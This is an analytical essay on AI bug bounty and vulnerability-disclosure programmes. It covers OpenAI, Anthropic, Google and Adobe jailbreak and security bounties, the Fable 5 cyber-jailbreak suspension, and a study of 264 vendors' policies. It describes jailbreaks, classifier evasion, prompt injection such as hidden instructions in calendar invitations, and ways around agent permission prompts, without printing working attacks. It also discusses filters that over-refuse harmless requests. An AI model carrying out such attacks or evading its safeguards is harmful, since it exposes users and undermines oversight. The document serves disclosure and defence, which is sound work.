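The bounty platform Cantina asks finders to pay a deposit with each submission. It keeps the deposit if the report is spam or low-effort AI output, and refunds it if the report is an honest mistake. In the example above, the careless sender would forfeit 99 of every 100 deposits, so a $50 deposit would turn an expected gain of $45 into a loss of about $4.50. The careful finder, with an expected gain of $300, would still take part as long as the platform rarely mistook honest errors for spam. Deposits are a promising remedy, although they are harder on people who have little cash or no ordinary bank account.

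Other platforms rely on a finder's record. Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until they earn their first reward, and Code4rena sets limits according to a score based on past reports. Node.js, an open-source project that uses HackerOne, blocked newcomers who had no score. Relying on records has some justification, since Sridhar and Ng report that the top 7% of hackers account for nearly 40% of valid submissions. But Mårten Mickos, then HackerOne's chief executive, told them that it takes at least two or three years to earn a strong reputation. A biologist who finds one dangerous jailbreak would not have that record, so an outright block could lose the report, while a daily limit would delay it only slightly.

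Companies have also begun to demand better evidence. GitHub now requires a working demonstration of each bug, and Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) makes a simple, reproducible test case a condition of payment. Google adjusts rewards for report quality, according to Wang and colleagues. An advantage of paying for quality is that a good newcomer can meet the standard immediately.

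However, companies can demand too much proof. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked passwords and keys, said bounty staff had closed its reports of exposed private keys without payment because it had not shown that the keys could be exploited. Showing that would have meant attacking the system. The problem is worse for some jailbreaks, because full proof would consist of the dangerous instructions themselves. A company could instead accept a partial or redacted answer and finish the test in-house.

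Sophos wants to automate part of the checking by running each submitted demonstration on a clean copy of the product before anyone reads the report. This could work well for AI flaws, since a computer can repeat a prompt many times and record how often it succeeds. In some cases, an expert would still have to judge whether the answers are dangerous.

Oyama and colleagues tried to calculate when such restrictions benefit the company. They added triage costs to the model of Gal-Or and colleagues, as well as a participation cost that only ethical finders bear. In their main example, stricter rules reduce the number of experts from about 26 to 9. If triage costs nothing, the vendor's total cost rises from 13.1 to 14.3 units, because attackers win more of the races. If triage is expensive enough, the savings on triage outweigh the added damage from attacks.

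The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on the company leaving its reward unchanged. In the same example, a company that keeps adjusting its reward never gains from stricter rules, since it could discourage reports more cheaply by paying less. The model also contains no worthless reports, so it omits the rules' main intended benefit. The model is better evidence that restrictions have a hidden drawback than that they usually do harm.

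A drop in reports can be easy to miss. As finders leave, those who remain face less competition and earn more each, so a platform's figures for the average participant improve while fewer vulnerabilities are reported overall. Oyama and colleagues offer a cautious test, under which a rule has certainly helped if the savings on triage and rewards exceed the loss from a severe breach multiplied by the drop in valid severe reports. Suppose a rule saves $60,000 a year and a breach would cost $500,000. The rule fails the test if the company receives even one fewer valid severe report. It may still have been worthwhile, because an attacker might never have found the unreported vulnerability.

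A company can avoid many invalid reports by inviting selected finders to a private programme. Public programmes on HackerOne involved 3.5 times as many hackers on average as private ones but received about ten times as many invalid reports, according to Sridhar and Ng. But private programmes, including the AI companies' private bounties, are closed to anyone who has not been invited.

### Whether repair is now the bottleneck

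Better filters will not help if most of the reports are real. Sophos thinks the main difficulty is shifting from filtering out noise to keeping up with genuine findings, even as the noise grows. It cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic's partners reported at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly twice the number of new CVE entries by mid-September that year.

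Skilled people are also finding more with the same tools. Michael Skelton of Bugcrowd told Sophos that when hackers find a way around a product's access controls, they now use AI to look for the same weakness across a customer's systems. They can find flaws in hours or days that once took years to emerge through a bounty programme.

If a team can repair 20 vulnerabilities a month and receives 30 valid reports, its backlog grows by 120 in a year. Paying for more reports would only lengthen the queue, so the money would be better spent on engineers, testing or faster patch delivery. Gal-Or and colleagues similarly conclude that a bounty is most valuable when the company can keep up with triage and repairs. AI may help by drafting patches, but someone still has to verify that they work and install them safely.

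Discovery still has value. A team with a backlog benefits from learning about a severe flaw if it can fix that one before twenty minor ones. Attackers can use AI too, so an unreported flaw may not stay unknown for long. Not every programme is overwhelmed. Sophos rewarded only about 52 reports in 2025, before Mythos Preview appeared, and says its firewall vulnerabilities have become harder to exploit over time.

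The case for treating repair as the bottleneck is strongest for ordinary software, especially open-source projects with few paid staff, and weaker for AI models. The 129,000 vulnerabilities were in software, so they are weak evidence of how many dangerous jailbreaks remain undiscovered, and a company can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks by retraining one filter. Paying for discovery may still make sense for AI models, provided the reward is for a new class of attack and not for each variation.

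Finders can also help with the repair. In May 2020 researchers at Code White, a German security company, reported a vulnerability in a Sophos firewall. Sophos reproduced it in about half a day and began sending out an automatic fix the same day. Eleven days later one of the researchers reported a possible way around that fix, and Sophos released a second fix. Most bounty programs pay for the first report of a flaw, but a company short of engineers might get more from paying the same person to attack the patch.

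## What the AI companies' programmes pay for

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all pay outsiders who report security flaws in their AI products. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay for universal jailbreaks that get a model to give detailed help with biological weapons, but only people they have vetted can take part. The table compares their main programmes in late 2026 with one from Adobe, which has built AI features into products such as Photoshop.

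| Programme | Who may enter, and on what terms | What it covers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Security Bug Bounty | Anyone; OpenAI authorises publication | Security flaws in ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and other products | Up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product, $100,000 for an exceptional one, about $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Anyone | Hijacked agents, leaked company secrets, evasion of account controls | Up to $7,500 |
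| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biological challenge | Up to $50,000 |
| Anthropic, Bug Bounty | Anyone; finder and company agree when to publish | Security flaws in infrastructure and code | Cash; $100 if a report only changes the documentation |
| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Universal jailbreaks that yield detailed biological information | Up to $35,000 |
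| Anthropic, cyber-jailbreak channel | Anyone; no NDA | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 that could help with cyberattacks | None |
| Google, AI bounty | Anyone; reasonable notice before publication | Attacks that turn an AI product against its user or leak data | Up to $20,000 |
| Adobe, AI Bonus Tier | Anyone | Security flaws in AI features of Acrobat, Firefly, Photoshop and others | Up to $15,000 |

### OpenAI's three price lists

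OpenAI launched its security bounty in April 2023, offering $200 for a minor finding and up to $20,000 for an exceptional one. It raised the maximum to $100,000 in March 2025, according to its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). The increase did little for people who found more typical serious flaws. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* reports that researchers at Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a vulnerability that let them read private chats, and describes OpenAI's rewards as rather low compared with those of its competitors.

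OpenAI had rewarded 209 submissions by March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. A year later, the total was 409 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The pace therefore rose from about nine awards a month to about 17. The higher maximum payout may have helped, but OpenAI also released many new products that year, each with its own flaws to find.

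In November 2026 the company raised its ordinary rewards too. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Bonuses now multiply the base reward. Punto Informatico gives a factor of 1.30 for a flaw in a recently launched feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report, plus a loyalty bonus for regular participants. The advertised maximum of $171,925 implies that the top loyalty tier is also worth 1.15:

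$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

The same factors raise the $30,000 base reward for a critical flaw to about $51,577. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that figure for a one-click takeover of a ChatGPT account, which previously earned $6,500. Both totals are OpenAI's illustrations, and Clubic notes that the company has not yet paid the larger one.

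A newcomer with no loyalty bonus would get $149,500 for the same exceptional report, so the scheme favours regulars without excluding others. OpenAI also applied the new ranges to reports it had not yet paid for, and topped up bounties from the previous 30 days. This is sensible, because finders who expect a rise might otherwise hold back their reports until it comes.

The Safety Bug Bounty, which opened to the public in March 2026, pays much less. It covers AI-specific failures that are not conventional security vulnerabilities, such as an agent that performs forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, or a model that reveals proprietary information about its reasoning. SecurityWeek puts the maximum at $7,500, for severe and consistently reproducible problems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, a report must also include clear steps for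 fixing the problem, because OpenAI says it "cannot reward requests for general product improvements".

The programme started in July 2025, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, and had made only six awards when that post appeared in 2026. The average award over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The post suggests the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. It also raises the possibilities that too few people know about the programme or that OpenAI interprets the rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which is right, because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejected or why. Lack of publicity seems the weakest explanation, since the security bounty on the same platform attracts plenty of reports. The requirement for a discrete fix probably excludes many real problems with learned behaviour.

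OpenAI's biology bounty has a much more precise target. In the first contest for GPT-5, described in *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), participants had to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. The first to succeed would win $25,000, and the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts would win $10,000. The contest for GPT-5.5 had five questions and lasted about three months.

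In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into an ongoing private programme and doubled the main reward to $50,000. The programme has covered only GPT-5.6 since the end of that month. A specialist who could otherwise earn $100 an hour and expects to spend 100 hours on the challenge needs a 40% chance of winning to break even at $25,000, but only 20% at $50,000. These figures leave out the smaller awards OpenAI may give for partial success, which are discretionary and so hard to count on.

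### Anthropic's bounties

Anthropic has been raising its rewards for jailbreaks since 2024. In August of that year, it offered up to $15,000 for novel universal jailbreaks of a safeguard system it had not yet released (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*). The programme covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In May 2025 the maximum rose to $25,000 for a test of Constitutional Classifiers, filters based on written principles about what a model may discuss. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), participants tried to break an unreleased version of the filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet until 18 May, then moved to a new programme on Claude Opus 4.

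Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes a now-standing programme that pays up to $35,000 per novel universal jailbreak. Accepted participants get a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of the latest model with its current classifiers, and they can report at any time. Anthropic scores the model's answers for detail and accuracy, and pays on a sliding scale. It also uses the programme to test whether its monitoring detects the attacks. Because Anthropic has authorised participants to attack this copy of the model, they should avoid some of the account suspensions that researchers have complained about.

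In 2025 the company also opened a form for reporting universal jailbreaks that were already circulating on social media or other public sites and could contribute to biological threats. It did not explicitly promise a reward for these reports. They are useful even though the reporter did not discover the jailbreak, because attackers can already use it and the company may not know about it.

Anthropic handles ordinary security flaws through a separate public bounty. In May 2026 it closed its unpaid disclosure programme to new reports and sent finders to the bounty instead. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and asks finders to agree with it on when to publish. Finders may report similar flaws to other companies. The rules require a working demonstration and let Anthropic close theoretical reports written by AI, which should reduce the number of plausible but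 worthless submissions.

Anthropic pays a single bounty for vulnerabilities that share an underlying cause. It is also working on a general fix for ways around the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent, and says it will probably close new reports of such flaws as duplicates if that fix would cover them. Anthropic therefore already groups software flaws by what would fix them, and the same test could identify duplicate jailbreaks.

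The security bounty excludes jailbreaks and refers people who find them to an email address. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has written that a malicious researcher with no legitimate, well-paid way to report a jailbreak might sell it on a black market.

### Fable 5 and the unpaid channel

By June 2026 Anthropic's standing jailbreak bounty mainly covered biology, so the jailbreak that caused the company the most trouble that month apparently fell outside it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, alongside Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners in cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

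The US government learned of Amazon's report and, on 12 June, imposed the export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone.

Anthropic considers the jailbreak minor. It had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a margin of safety around the dangerous ones. In its view, the Amazon technique unblocked only requests within that margin, giving access to routine defensive work. The company found that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities.

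It trained a new classifier anyway, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

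Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days, and Anthropic probably lost far more in sales alone than the $35,000 it would have paid for a universal biological jailbreak. But the size of the loss is weak evidence that a bounty would have prevented the episode, because Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak without one, and the government might have intervened even if Anthropic had heard about it first.

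After the suspension, Anthropic opened its unpaid cyber-jailbreak channel on HackerOne and began setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic's terms therefore depend on the subject of the jailbreak. A researcher who reports a biology jailbreak can earn a large reward but has to keep the jailbreak secret, while one who reports a cyberattack jailbreak earns no money but can get public credit. The unpaid channel may be the better offer for a researcher who wants a job or a reputation, but someone who needs to be paid for 100 hours of work has less reason to use it.

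### Google, Adobe and the companies that exclude jailbreaks

Google extended its existing bounty to generative AI in October 2023. Richardson and Hansen (2023), in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*, explained that the company wanted to encourage research and show finders exactly what was in scope. In the extended bounty's first year, Google received over 140 reports about its generative AI products and paid more than $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to make a change.

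That works out at roughly 23 changes, at a little over $2,000 each if all the money went to reports that led to one. Google says the rate was similar across its whole bounty programme, and Sophos paid for about 19% of submissions to its programme for ordinary software. Reports about AI were therefore about as useful as others, even though many researchers were interested in jailbreaks that Google would not accept. These results predate the recent surge in machine-written reports, so the proportion may be lower now.

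Google started a separate AI programme in October 2025 that pays up to $20,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. The reward depends mainly on the attack's effect and the product's importance, so a flaw in Google Search earns more than the same flaw in NotebookLM, a research assistant. The highest categories are attacks that make an AI system take harmful actions and attacks that leak a user's sensitive information. The programme also pays for attacks that steal a model's complete confidential parameters, and for planted content that manipulates another user's assistant, such as a calendar invitation with hidden instructions.

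Google still excludes jailbreaks, but it restricts publication less than the private bounties do. To be paid, a finder must give Google reasonable notice and time to fix the flaw, and can then decide what to publish. Google summarises this policy as "we buy bugs, not silence". The policy would be harder to defend for a jailbreak that still worked on other companies' models.

Adobe's AI Bonus Tier pays for flaws in named features, including the assistants in Acrobat and Photoshop and the image and video models in Firefly. This limit lets Adobe pay for AI flaws without taking on the whole problem of model safety. Adobe tells researchers which attacks interest it most, including prompt injection and misuse of the model, links to the relevant documentation, and lists what it excludes, so they can estimate the chance of acceptance before starting work. It plans to add its mobile and desktop products.

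Other leading developers are less open to reports about their models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that only OpenAI and Anthropic have a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) all exclude jailbreaks and problems with model content from their programmes. xAI gives an email address for reporting them, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply from it.

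The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers' safety practices, looked at disclosure and bug bounties for its Summer 2026 index. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that its outside experts gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. The category covers more than bounties, so the grades do not measure how well any single programme works. Google DeepMind's grade is striking, though, because it matches those of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that pay for jailbreaks.

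### Why security flaws and dangerous content get different programmes

An open programme suits a security flaw because the company can usually check the report without knowing who sent it. Suppose a finder reports that a planted message makes an assistant send out its user's mail. The finder can demonstrate this on two accounts of their own, so nobody else's data is at risk. The company's security staff can repeat the attack, see where the mail went and change the product. Once they have fixed the flaw, the finder can usually publish without giving attackers much help. An open programme also brings in people with more kinds of skill, though the company has more reports to triage.

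A biological jailbreak is harder to handle this way. The proof is dangerous, someone with specialist training has to judge whether it is accurate, and the company cannot easily tell testers from people who want the answers. A closed programme lets the company check applicants' backgrounds, give them authorised access and share the test questions under a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic gave a more practical reason in 2025, saying it limited entry so that it could give timely feedback on submissions.

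The fixed set of questions also spares companies from having to decide the value of every odd response, which they cite as a reason not to pay for jailbreaks. With ten questions and a required standard of answer, a jailbreak either passes or fails. But real attackers do not have to pass the same test. An attacker might need an answer to only one question and be willing to use a different prompt for each step.

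Anthropic and OpenAI originally ran their biological contests for limited periods. A time limit makes sense for testing a safeguard before release, when the company needs results by a certain date and can have experts ready to read them, but less sense for a product that stays on sale after the contest closes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want programmes that accept reports throughout the year and cover both cyber and biological jailbreaks. Both companies now accept reports of biological jailbreaks year-round. Neither pays for cyber jailbreaks on similar terms, although Anthropic occasionally runs targeted contests within its programme.

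Closed entry still excludes people who could contribute. Anthropic looks for experienced testers, and OpenAI asks applicants for their affiliation and experience. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* suggests letting other applicants prove themselves in a test environment that contains no sensitive information, where a language model could do some of the grading. This is a good compromise because a company could test a talented amateur's skill before sharing its biological questions. It would still have to check whether a skilled jailbreaker could be trusted with them.

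The rewards do not show which flaws the companies consider most dangerous to the public. OpenAI pays up to twice as much for an exceptional security flaw as for a universal biological jailbreak, before bonuses. This is possibly because a flaw in ChatGPT puts OpenAI's own customers at risk and could be sold to others, while most victims of a biological attack would have no connection to the company.

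### When nobody wins

A jailbreak contest that ends without a winner is weak evidence of strong safeguards unless the company also reports how many people took part and how long they tried. When OpenAI announced its ongoing biology programme, it gave neither figure for the earlier contests and didn't say whether anyone had won. It doubled the reward, perhaps because nobody had won or perhaps only to attract more applicants.

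If 100 people enter a contest with the same independent chance of success and nobody wins, the arithmetic is the same as for 100 failed attacks on a repaired filter. The result is fairly good evidence that fewer than 3% of similar people could succeed with similar effort. It is poor evidence against a rate of 1%, because the safeguards would survive the contest 37% of the time at that rate. If 1,000 equally capable attackers later made the same effort, a 1% rate would mean that at least one would almost certainly get through.

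The evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests, because contestants are not independent. Many know the same techniques, and if those fail, 100 people may provide little more evidence than ten. Some may enter and barely try. People with unusual methods may also stay out because they dislike the NDA or can earn more elsewhere.

A strict standard for winning can also exclude jailbreaks that are useful to attackers. If a jailbreak gets an adequate answer to each question 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would succeed on all ten questions in a single run only about 11% of the time (0.8^10), and on all five about 33% of the time (0.8^5). A contestant with one run at the ten-question test would probably fail, but an attacker with the same jailbreak would usually get the one answer they wanted. Partial awards give contestants a reason to report jailbreaks that fall short of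 the full standard.

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of the model, although expert testers were still trying. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about three days before the suspension. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that someone had found a universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol has different safeguards, but its jailbreak is a reason not to conclude too much from a short period in which nobody finds one.

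A company can also make its safeguards look stronger by refusing more requests. A filter that blocked every question about biology would defeat most contestants, but it would be useless to biologists. Contest results therefore need to include how often the same safeguards refuse harmless requests. Anthropic usefully admitted that its new classifier interrupts more ordinary coding, but it did not say how many more requests the classifier stops.

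When someone wins a contest, the company learns that at least one person can defeat the safeguards, but learns little about how many others could. It learns more from how the winner did it, how long the work took and whether a repair stops similar attacks. Under the current agreements, outsiders learn these details only if the company chooses to share them.

### Companies that grade their own flaws

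In all these programmes, the company that built the product also decides what a report is worth. Anthropic pays only for jailbreaks that reveal substantial harmful information "based on our sole criteria and discretion", and its grading rubric is internal. OpenAI's security bounty starts from Bugcrowd's public ratings, but OpenAI can change a rating at its sole discretion. It promises a detailed explanation when it lowers one. In Anthropic's security bounty, the company also decides whether the finder acted in good faith.

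A low rating protects the company's reputation and saves it some money. Barton-Cooper and Gleave fear that two developers could rate the same jailbreak very differently, and so fix it with different urgency. Participants in the closed programmes cannot easily challenge a rating in public, because the NDA covers the prompts and answers they would need to show.

This does not prove that companies grade unfairly. OpenAI's six safety awards might reflect strict grading or a shortage of good reports, and the published figures fit both. Companies also have a reason to grade fairly, since one known for cheating finders would receive fewer reports. That incentive is stronger in an open programme, where finders can compare experiences, than in one that requires silence.

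Anthropic's clearest response is its draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. The company acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to judge severity, which leaves developers unsure what to fix first and governments unsure when to act. It has published the scoring criteria with worked examples and invited criticism. Because the criteria are public, a finder can use them to argue that a rating is wrong.

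But a common scale does not determine who applies it. The capability-gain score, for example, depends on which other models and tools the assessor chooses for comparison. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic named eight models that could produce the same demonstration of an exploit, so others with access to the evidence could check its reasoning. CAISI's favourable opinion concerned the strength of the safeguards, and Anthropic does not say that CAISI also endorsed the company's rating of Amazon's jailbreak as minor.

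Companies have a better case for secrecy in biology, where an attacker could learn from a detailed rubric which parts of an answer matter most. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think a rubric can be detailed enough for an expert to apply, and point to BioTIER as one standard that developers could draw on. If parts of the rubric had to stay confidential, a company could show the full version to an outside specialist under an NDA and have them hear appeals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let the company overrule the specialist only with its leadership's approval, and would require it to publish how often it did so.

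## Where no one accepts or pays for reports

Most companies that sell AI products offer outsiders who report flaws much less than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 96 (36%) had no channel for reports. About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had an unpaid disclosure programme, and 21 (8%) gave only an email address or a similar contact. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

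### How the study worked

The researchers chose vendors from lists published by Gartner, a market research company, in nine product categories that include AI models, coding assistants and data-science platforms. They counted each company once and left out firms that merely put a chatbot on their website. To find the policies, they searched the main bounty platforms, the web, and security.txt files, in which websites name their security contacts, and then checked each company's own site. They may have missed some channels, but a finder probably would have too.

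This search produced 168 documents, which the researchers divided into 15 kinds of content, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour. They extracted 422 passages from the 48 policies that mentioned AI. Two researchers independently classified a random 100 of these passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). One researcher then classified the rest.

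Gartner's lists favour established products, so the results may not apply to small companies. A preliminary look suggested that those companies had not yet adopted explicit rules for AI flaws. Published policies may also not show everything a company does, since it may accept AI reports under general rules or test its products privately. The policy data end in August 2025, before Google opened its separate AI programme and OpenAI opened its safety bounty to the public. Both companies already accepted reports of some kind, so these changes don't help people who find flaws in products from the 96 vendors without a reporting channel.

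### What the policies cover

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. They call 46 (17%) proactive because these companies clarify how to report AI flaws. Nine of the 46, including Microsoft, Anthropic and the travel site Skyscanner, encourage such reports. Another 29, such as Apple and Amazon, add AI to their existing lists with little explanation, and the remaining eight, including OpenAI at the time, direct AI problems to a separate unpaid channel. The 115 "silent" vendors (44%) have a policy or contact but do not mention AI.

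The remaining 103 (39%) are "restrictive", a label that makes many of them sound more hostile than they may be. Only seven explicitly refuse AI reports, and one of those, the bank Nubank, describes its exclusion as temporary. The other 96 are the vendors with no channel, many of which may never have considered the matter. (The 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse add up to 53, slightly more than the 48 counted as mentioning AI, so the boundaries are approximate.)

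The policies that do mention AI differ greatly by type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

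These shares rest on very few vendors. If one more vendor accepted jailbreaks, the figure would rise from 27% to 36%. The shares also leave out every vendor that does not mention the flaw, so the three that explicitly accept jailbreaks are only about 1% of the whole sample. Still, the order of the table fits the view that companies care more about the outcome than the technology, since they readily accept reports of exposed data or stolen models but mostly refuse reports of bad answers.

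Among vendors that exclude AI flaws, eight said such reports showed too little security impact, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, five said it could not be reproduced reliably, and four considered the risk low. Only two, one of them OpenAI, said the flaws could not be fixed. A finder can answer some of these objections with better evidence, for example by showing that a strange answer leads to a change in someone else's account.

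Pay is harder to compare, because only 33 bounties published rewards that applied to AI flaws. Twenty paid the same for AI flaws as for other flaws of similar severity, nine generally paid more, and four paid less.

The difference in legal protection is larger. Of the policies that mention AI, 67% include a safe harbour, compared with 18% of those that don't. This is probably because companies with more thorough policies tend to do both, not because mentioning AI leads a company to protect researchers. Policies that mention AI are also about twice as likely to commit to response times. But a finder who tests a chatbot from a vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI will often have neither a clear scope nor a promise that the company won't sue.

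### Complaints that reach the news

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. The incidents ran to the end of 2024 and involved 47 of the vendors. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of the incidents and misinformation for another 15%, but only about 5% of vendors treated such content problems as in scope.

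The mismatch is weak evidence that bounties cover the wrong flaws. The database depends heavily on news reports, and a journalist is more likely to hear about an offensive answer than about a data leak that a company quietly fixed. A company also has little need to pay someone to discover a failure that newspapers have already reported. Piao and colleagues recommend dedicated channels for safety complaints and monitoring of trends, rather than asking vendors to put all these problems in scope. That approach suits biased answers better because the pattern matters more than any single case.

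### Who is left out

Small operators that build on another company's model are probably the hardest group to count, because many are missing from Gartner's lists. Among the vendors in the study, 48% of model providers had a disclosure programme that addressed AI, compared with 17% of the others. If a finder discovers that planted text makes a small company's booking assistant reveal customers' details, ideally both the company and the model's developer would hear about it.

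If an operator publishes no channel for reports, the finder can try its general support address and then ask CERT/CC for help, although CERT/CC may decline a minor case. The finder should stop testing once the flaw is clear from test accounts, because the operator has not promised not to sue. Piao and colleagues want operators either to forward reports to the model's developer or to name the models they use and link to the developers' policies. Even a company with no security staff could do the second.

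Data-science platforms, which businesses use to prepare data and train their own models, are the most likely to have no channel for reports. About 68% of these vendors lacked one, against 8% of model providers. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find these platforms harder to reach than a public chatbot. That is a reasonable explanation, but a flaw in one could still expose a client's training data or let an attacker poison a model before anyone uses it. The person who finds the flaw will often work for one of the platform's clients. The best route may then be for the client to report it through its support contract, because a vendor that isn't interested in reports from volunteers may still listen to a paying customer.

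Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so no one has a complete list of its users. A developer that accepts a report can correct the next version and warn the public, but old copies will keep running. The finder can also notify the sites that host the model and any operators known to use it. Notifying them matters most for prompt injection and other attacks that harm an operator's customers. A jailbreak is less urgent if the person running the model can remove its safeguards anyway.

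Open-source projects often accept vulnerability reports but have no money to pay for them. The Internet Bug Bounty, a jointly sponsored fund, stopped taking submissions at the end of March 2026, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. Node.js relied on the fund for its rewards and has no bounty budget of its own, according to its *discontinuing security bug bounties*. It ended payments but still accepts and triages reports. curl also still takes reports without paying for them (curl, 2026). When its bounty ended, it moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, then decided this was a mistake and moved it back from 1 March.

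Someone who finds a flaw in such a tool can report it through the project's own channel and, ideally, offer a patch. It also helps to understand the flaw before reporting it. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects and found that maintainers did more to validate reports written with AI assistance, but followed up less on bugs that AI had discovered. This is a correlation, and the bugs AI discovered may have been less important.

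Five large technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have contributed $12.5 million to help open-source maintainers deal with the surge, according to daily.dev's *stop using ai to submit bug reports says google*. The money will pay for AI triage tools, which should make it easier for volunteers to read reports, but it does not replace the rewards that finders have lost.

### Why a company may not want reports

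Where no law requires a reporting channel, a company may decide that reading reports takes too much staff time. Piao and colleagues think many AI vendors are young companies that put growth before security processes. An operator with three engineers would have to take time from building its product to triage reports. Daniel Stenberg of curl complained, in remarks quoted in ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, that a bad report takes longer to discard when it looks convincing. Maintainers told Axios, in *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), that autonomous agents were now flooding them with such reports.

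A company may also see no point in receiving reports of flaws it cannot fix. Operators have a stronger case for this than developers do, but even an operator can restrict its own product and pass the report on.

The phrase in the title of Piao and colleagues' study comes from the rules of Google's abuse programme, which described abuse risks as "often inherent to product features". Google still ran a reward programme for people who found these risks, and explained that the remedy was often to protect a feature from misuse at scale instead of disabling it.

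Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies stay silent because they fear a written record will help plaintiffs. That explanation is harder to assess. They point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI, but backed away from that position after a public backlash. This shows that liability matters to at least one developer, but not that any company closed a channel because of it.

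Ten vendors in the study ran private bounties for invited researchers, and some of those with no channel may test with their own staff or hired testers. About a quarter of the 96 vendors without a channel published a security statement or a page about their practices. The remaining 72 or so, roughly 27% of the sample, offered no public information about security. However thorough a vendor's private testing is, a customer who finds a leak by accident still needs somewhere to send the evidence, so Piao and colleagues recommend that every vendor publish at least an email address.

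### A missing bounty is not missing security

A company without a bounty may still fix its products well. Cursor's disclosure policy did not mention AI flaws when Piao and colleagues examined it, but the company had already released a patch and an advisory for a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent. Nextcloud, which makes open-source file-sharing software, has suspended bounty payments because of worthless AI-generated reports. According to heise online, it still evaluates valid reports, fixes the flaws and credits the finders.

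Mozilla's *Web and Services Bug Bounty Program* also accepts no new submissions from 11 September 2026 until early 2027, except for critical findings. This pause delays less serious reports, but it does not show that Mozilla's own engineers have stopped looking for flaws.

A bounty can be an equally misleading sign of good security. If it excludes jailbreaks, someone who has found one may be no better off than if the company had no bounty. Acknowledged reports, published advisories and prompt fixes are better evidence.

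### 0DIN buys reports about other companies' models

If a vendor will not take a report, the finder can sometimes sell it to a third party that promises to pass it on. Mozilla launched the 0Day Investigative Network (0DIN) for this purpose in June 2024, according to CyberMaterial. The programme buys reports about widely used models and applications, whether or not their makers run a bounty. It covers open-weight models such as Llama 4 and BLOOM, as well as models from Google, Meta and xAI, which all exclude jailbreaks from their own programmes.

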